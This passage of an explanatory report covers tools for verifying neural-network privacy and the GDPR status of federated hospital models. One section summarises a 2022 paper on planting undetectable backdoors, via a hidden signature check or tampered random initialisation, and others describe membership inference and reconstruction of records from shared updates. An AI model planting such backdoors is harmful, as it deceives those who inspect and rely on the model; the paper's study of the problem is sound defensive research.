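Reshef and colleagues' tool, Sphynx, trains a random sample of the alternatives and predicts a range for each weight that should cover its value in the rest. It then verifies one "hyper-network" whose weights are these ranges. In the first example above, suppose the weight on $x_1$ in the first neuron varies between 1.9 and 2.1 across the alternatives, and every other weight stays the same. For the inputs 1.0 and 0.3, $h_1$ then lies between 1.6 and 1.8 and the score lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the diagnosis is the same whoever is left out.

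Across three datasets of personal and financial records, Sphynx trained about 7% of the alternatives and verified a neighbourhood in about a second or less. It was correct in 93% of cases. Most errors were false alarms, but it wrongly classified an average of 1.1% of the neighbourhoods as private, and 9% in the worst setting.

Those errors occur because the ranges are predictions. For the smallest census network, they covered about 94.6% of the alternatives, leaving out those for roughly 1,800 people. Many of the networks left out may still give the same label, but the proof does not cover them. Sphynx is therefore useful for finding networks that leak, but its approval is not a guarantee for every person in the data.

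### Adding noise only where the networks disagree

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, extend the idea from chosen inputs to every possible input. Their system, LUCID, stands between the network and its users, who see only the predicted label. It aims for individual differential privacy (iDP), which protects the people in one particular dataset $D$. For every dataset $D'$ that differs from $D$ by one record, and every set $S$ of outputs, it requires

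$$e^{-\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) \le P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) .$$

Ordinary differential privacy makes a similar demand for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, which usually takes more noise.

The released network and its alternatives give different labels mostly near the boundary between classes, where the network is least confident. LUCID searches for the highest confidence at which any alternative gives a different label and uses it as a threshold. It returns the label unchanged when confidence is above the threshold and chooses the label partly at random otherwise. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, scores of 0.60 and 0.40 differ by 0.20, so the user gets the real prediction. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 differ by only 0.04, so LUCID randomises the answer. It also stores that answer and reuses it, because otherwise a user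 could repeat the query and average away the noise.

With two classes, a randomised answer matches the network's own prediction about 62% of the time when $\varepsilon = 1$ and half the time, as expected by chance, when $\varepsilon = 0$.

To find the threshold, LUCID groups similar alternatives into hyper-networks and gives the problem to an optimisation program. If a group's weight ranges are too wide to give a useful bound, LUCID splits the group. Finding the threshold took 4.8 hours on average for networks with two to four hidden layers of 30 to 100 neurons, and for small convolutional networks. The four datasets covered census records, credit defaults, Twitter spam accounts and the hijacking of computers to mine cryptocurrency.

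With $\varepsilon = 0$, LUCID lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Running every input through all the alternatives would have lowered it by only 0.12 points, but each answer would have taken about 25 seconds. With $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with LUCID, 14.3 with DP-SGD and 2.7 with ALIBI, another private training method.

The comparison with DP-SGD probably overstates LUCID's advantage. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 1 should have allowed much less noise, yet DP-SGD's accuracy did not improve, which suggests poor settings were holding it back. DP-SGD also protects people when the weights are public, while LUCID protects only the labels and requires the network to stay secret.

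An $\varepsilon$ of 0 promises perfect privacy only if the threshold is treated as fixed, but the threshold comes from the private data. If leaving out one patient would raise it, some inputs would get a definite answer with the patient's record and a random one without it, and that difference could reveal that the patient took part. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, make the general point that one cannot safely match the noise to a single dataset's sensitivity, because that sensitivity depends on the data.

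### Bounding the alternatives without training them

The standard remedy is smooth sensitivity, which also considers datasets further away. If $A_k$ is the largest effect that one record can have in any dataset within $k$ changes of the real one, the noise depends on

$$\max_k\; e^{-\beta k} A_k ,$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly distant datasets stop mattering. One changed record can alter this quantity only gradually, so the amount of noise reveals little. But nobody could train a network for every dataset within $k$ changes.

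Ghitu and Wicker build on abstract gradient training, a method by Sosnin and colleagues that bounds all of those networks in a single run. Suppose the trainer clips each record's gradient for a weight to between $-1$ and 1 and uses batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. Replacing one record in the first batch can then move that weight by at most $0.1 \times 2/100 = 0.002$. The method carries this range into the next step, where the gradients also become ranges because they depend on the weights. It ends with an interval for each weight that is proved, rather than predicted as in Sphynx, to contain that weight's value in any network trained with up to $k$ records added, removed or replaced.

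Earlier research used the intervals to protect a classifier's answers. Ghitu and Wicker extend them to numerical predictions and to training, where the intervals determine how much noise to add to the weights. On handwritten digits and film reviews, their training method beat DP-SGD at small values of $\varepsilon$ when both used the same batch size and learning rate. Those shared settings may not be the best for DP-SGD. The researchers also acknowledge that their bounds work for a narrower range of models.

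Federated learning makes retraining especially impractical. Every hospital would have to repeat its part of the training to show what would have happened without one patient, and Sphynx would need thousands of these repetitions. Phones could not repeat a run exactly, because different phones would be available the next time. Bounding the alternatives during the original run looks more promising, but to protect whole clients, the intervals would have to cover everything a client contributes.

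### Rounding and coverage

Robustness certificates apply only to the inputs someone checked and the changes someone specified. A certificate for one patient's scan does not cover the next patient's. If it was issued for small changes to every pixel, it also does not cover a rotated copy of the same scan, which may look almost the same to a doctor but differ greatly pixel by pixel.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. If the true lower bound is $-0.00001$ and the program overestimates it by 0.00002, the program reports "certified" instead of "unknown". Some tools, such as PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, keep their bounds valid under floating-point arithmetic. The competition discourages careless answers by deducting 150 points for a wrong result and awarding only 10 for a correct one.

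A SecureCROWN result just above zero is not strictly a proof, because the constant that prevents division by zero slightly shifts CROWN's lines, which may then no longer enclose the true values. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this could change a verdict when the bound is very close to zero, and they leave a provably sound correction to future work. Reassuringly, they saw no changed verdicts even with a constant 1,000 times larger.

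### Robust training can increase leakage

Training a network to be robust can make it less private. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained to resist altered inputs, including some trained for certified robustness. Robust training increased the advantage of membership inference attacks by up to 4.5 times.

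Robust training can weaken privacy, probably because it makes the network fit a whole neighbourhood around each training example, which gives each example more influence. The network may then be noticeably more stable around people in the training data than around others, and an attacker can test for that difference. The size of the effect depends on the model and how it was trained, so a hospital that asks for a more robust model should have the model's privacy tested again.

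### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who controls the whole training process. In the paper's first construction, the trainer adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. The check reads certain fine details of the input as a message with a digital signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The trainer has the secret signing key, and so can trigger the backdoor by slightly changing almost any input. Nobody else can feasibly produce a valid signature, so someone who can only query the network has no practical way to find an input where its answer differs from the original classifier's.

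An inspector with access to the weights might notice the signature check. In a second construction, for a simpler type of model built on random features, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers chosen at the start and then trains normally. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with all the weights and training data, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

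Sound certificates remain true under the theorem. If a trigger lies within the permitted change to an input, it can alter the prediction, so a sound verifier will never certify that prediction. But an efficient verifier must then almost always fail on the matching honest model too, because otherwise a certificate would show which model was clean. An "unknown" verdict on such models is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. A certificate for changes smaller than the trigger is still possible, but it would not rule out the backdoor.

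## Federated hospital models under European data protection law

Hospitals that train a model together in the European Union must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives medical records extra protection. Federated training keeps each hospital's records at that hospital, but the hospitals must still show that they are allowed to use the records and that they protect them.

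*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that hospitals want to use federated learning because, although there may be many patients in total, separate health systems hold their records and cannot easily combine them. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) gives brain tumours as an example. The tumours vary so much, and laboratories prepare and stain tissue so differently, that no single site had enough data.

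### A two-hospital network

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish heart-failure pilot with two healthcare providers. In such a network, each provider trains on its own records and shares only model weights. The Swedish privacy authority assessed the pilot and concluded that the weights might expose patient data. A limited search found no detailed public account of the pilot's protections, though one may exist, so it is unclear whether the pilot used differential privacy.

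With only two hospitals, secure aggregation would have done little to hide their updates from each other. Hospitals A and B both need the average of their weights to start the next round, so B can subtract its own contribution to get A's update and then try to reconstruct A's records. With a third hospital, this would work only if two of them pooled their updates.

This matters legally because the other hospital may recognise a patient more easily than a stranger would, since some people with heart failure will have visited both hospitals.

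### Are the updates personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

Staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and at Spain's data protection agency wrote the European Union paper, which does not represent official EDPS policy. They write that personal data may be present in the local training data, the updates and the resulting models. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must assess at the outset whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates.

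The paper understates the risk for a network like the Swedish one when it says that reconstruction will work for only a fraction of the training data and may be impossible in most cases. Small, fully connected networks trained on tabular data are among the easiest targets, and under favourable conditions attackers have recovered every record a client held.

A reconstructed record might contain an age, an admission date and some blood results, but no name. Whether such a record is personal data may depend on who holds it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recognised in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning that Deloitte could not link a comment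 to the person who wrote it without additional information. The people who had commented complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation can in some circumstances prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, so the Single Resolution Board had to tell them about the transfer to Deloitte even if Deloitte could never identify them.

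The ruling did not involve machine learning, but its reasoning suggests how to treat an update from which someone could extract patient records:

- For hospital A, which sends the update, the extracted records are personal data because A can match them to its own files.
- For hospital B, they probably are if B treats some of the same patients or can otherwise identify them.
- For an outside coordinator with no other information about the patients, they might not be.

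Hospital A should therefore tell its patients which parties will receive such updates, even if the coordinator could not identify the patients. It would not need to do so if the updates revealed nothing usable about any individual, for example because the hospital had added enough noise.

The CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the regulation's definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation are identical to the GDPR's. The CJEU sent the case back to the lower court, where the dispute continues.

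### Is the trained model personal data?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that national regulators apply the GDPR consistently. In December 2024, it concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a model can contain only numbers and still not be anonymous, because its weights may have absorbed information that someone could later extract.

Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The regulator must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time, any additional information available and how technology is developing.

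This test requires more than a conceivable attack, so the Swedish authority's finding that weights "might" expose patients would not be enough without a judgement of how likely that was. The hospitals also cannot rely on a low average risk, because a model that fully exposes one patient in 1,000 still fails the test for that patient.

Who can access a model affects how much evidence a regulator should expect. The EDPB distinguishes a model that only employees can use from one that anyone can download. A federated hospital model falls between the two, since every partner usually receives the weights.

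The EDPB's opinion lists four kinds of evidence: the model's design, reviews of whether engineers built it as planned, tests against attacks, and documentation. It names differential privacy as one possible design measure. None of this evidence is conclusive by itself, and the EDPB rightly says that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the test covered.

If hospitals train a model unlawfully but then make it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the unlawful training should not affect later use of the model. If personal data remain in the model, another hospital that wants to use it must check whether its developers trained it lawfully. This gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so regulators have good reason to examine such claims closely.

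Even with an anonymous model, the GDPR applies when a doctor enters a new patient's record to get a prediction.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. This could have helped a coordinator argue that updates are not personal data when it holds them. The EDPB and the EDPS objected, and the head of the EDPS warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

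The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that they kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. They also want to allow some uses of sensitive data for training AI models, with new safeguards. This change could matter more to hospitals than the definition.

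None of this is law yet. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that talks in Parliament had paused because its largest political group was divided. For now, hospitals should work with the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it.

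### Six duties and the evidence for them

Hospitals have duties under the GDPR if they use personal data at any stage. Local training always uses personal data, so these duties apply even if the result is anonymous.

**Lawful basis.** The hospitals need a legal ground for the training. A private clinic might rely on its legitimate interests, but it must identify a specific and lawful interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and weigh it against the patients' interests. A public hospital would normally need another ground, such as a task in the public interest. Using health data also requires a separate exception to a general ban, which the EDPB's opinion does not cover. A theorem cannot provide any of these grounds, though it can support a claim that the hospitals chose a less intrusive method.

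Purpose limitation requires the hospitals to say what the training is for. The EDPB expects details such as the type of model, its intended functions and any plans to sell it. Attestation can show that only the approved program received the records, but it cannot show that predicting readmissions is compatible with the reason the hospital first collected them. It also does not stop a partner from later using the finished model to help set insurance prices.

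**Data minimisation** requires the hospitals to use only data that they need for the purpose. The European Union paper counts federated learning as a benefit because less data moves, but concedes in a footnote that it does not reduce the amount each hospital uses locally. Differential privacy does not ensure minimisation either, because a model could train on postcodes it does not need and still be differentially private. Training the model with and without postcodes would provide better evidence. If accuracy stays the same, the hospitals should leave them out. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the training used only the permitted columns.

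**Security.** Formal evidence is most directly useful for the security duty. A theorem can show that a coordinator sees only the sum of the updates, and attestation can identify the software on its server. But the hospitals must also protect the original records, staff accounts and encryption keys, so they still need ordinary security audits. The European Union paper points out that with no central store, one breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. It also warns that attackers can look for the weakest participant.

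**Accountability.** The hospitals must be able to show that they comply. Rizzini and colleagues argue that keeping data local is not enough for this, because organisations must also show that training followed their declared policies. They propose a permanent record, with proofs attached, of what each client submitted, which submissions the server accepted and how it combined them. Such a record would be strong evidence about the computation, but the EDPB also expects documents that no proof system can produce. These include the data protection officer's advice, an assessment of the risks to patients, and reports of who tested the model, when and how.

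Poor documentation can be a breach in itself. If a regulator cannot confirm from the evidence that the hospitals effectively anonymised the model, it may conclude that they failed in their duty of accountability, even if it has not reconstructed a patient's record.

Patients can, with some exceptions, ask a hospital to delete their data. Deleting a record from the database does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it and the influence can stay. If it is not, the hospitals may have to retrain it or remove the influence in some other way. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a new model's committed dataset did not contain the deleted record, but it would not rule out a slightly altered copy. Differential privacy does not delete anything, but it can support the argument that the original model reveals very little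 about the patient.

Permanent audit records could conflict with the right to erasure if they contain patient data. Commitments with random openings can largely avoid this conflict. Once the hospital destroys the record and the opening, the remaining commitment reveals nothing about the record.

### Why no epsilon is a legal threshold

The EDPB's opinion does not recommend a value of $\varepsilon$, and no single number could replace its test. The test requires regulators to judge how likely it is that someone could obtain a person's data, whereas $\varepsilon$ limits how much that person's participation can change the odds of any result.

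Under the same privacy limit, how sure someone can become that a patient's data was used in training depends on how sure they were beforehand. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each patient, and ignoring $\delta$, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a patient was in a heart-failure clinic's training data could become at most about 2.7% sure, while someone who started at 50% could reach about 73%.

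A guarantee can also be weak even when $\varepsilon$ is small. If it covers single admissions, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per admission allows an $\varepsilon$ of up to 10 for a patient admitted ten times. The value of $\delta$ matters too, since a $\delta$ of 0.001 would allow a program to publish the full records of about ten patients in 10,000.

Data can be anonymous without differential privacy. Nobody could realistically identify a patient from the average age of a million people, rounded to the nearest year. Yet publishing that figure without noise does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$ with a small $\delta$, because in rare cases one person's age could change the rounded figure.

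NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims, SP 800-226, treat $\varepsilon$ as one part of a claim that also depends on the privacy unit, the trust assumptions, the implementation and the security of the underlying data. For a hospital network, a regulator could turn this into questions such as:

1. What are $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in total, over every round, every tuning run and every released model?
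2. Does the guarantee protect one admission, one patient at one hospital, or one patient across all the hospitals? If two hospitals each allow an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for the same patient, the total can reach 4.
3. Does it hold against the coordinator and the other hospitals, or only against outsiders who see the finished model?
4. Who adds the noise, and what shows that they added it in the run that produced this model?
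5. Who checked the code for errors in clipping, random numbers and privacy accounting?
6. Who can still read the original records?

The third question would have been crucial in Sweden, because central differential privacy would still have given the server each provider's exact weights.

### How much weight a formal guarantee deserves

Supporters of differential privacy can argue that it is the best available evidence that a model is anonymous. Regulators have to consider future technology as well as present attacks. Differential privacy's guarantee is a theorem, so unlike a set of tests, it covers both if its assumptions hold. The guarantee also applies to every patient, as the EDPB's test for anonymity does.

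Critics reply that the theorem covers less than the law does. Differential privacy does not determine whether the hospitals had a right to use the records, used too many, or informed the patients. It also lets a model learn patterns about groups of patients, which an insurer could use to refuse someone cover. Boutros warns that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy, which a privacy guarantee does not address.

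The critics are right about the scope of the guarantee. Within that scope, a theorem should still count for more than a list of failed attacks if it gives a small $\varepsilon$ for each patient, holds against everyone who receives the model, and comes with evidence that the code and the training run were correct.

Small networks have difficulty achieving such a guarantee. Suppose one hospital trains a model with 1,000 weights for 100 rounds, using all its patients in each round and limiting each patient's gradient to length 1. To get a total $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1 with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it could add noise with a standard deviation of 50 to every weight in every round. The noise in each round would have a total length of about 1,600. With 1,000 patients, the combined gradient would have a length of at most 1,000, so it would always be smaller than the noise. With 10,000 patients, it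 could be up to about six times longer than the noise. A large hospital group might therefore be able to offer its regulator a strong guarantee, while two providers with a few hundred heart-failure patients each might have to rely on a simpler model or weaker evidence.
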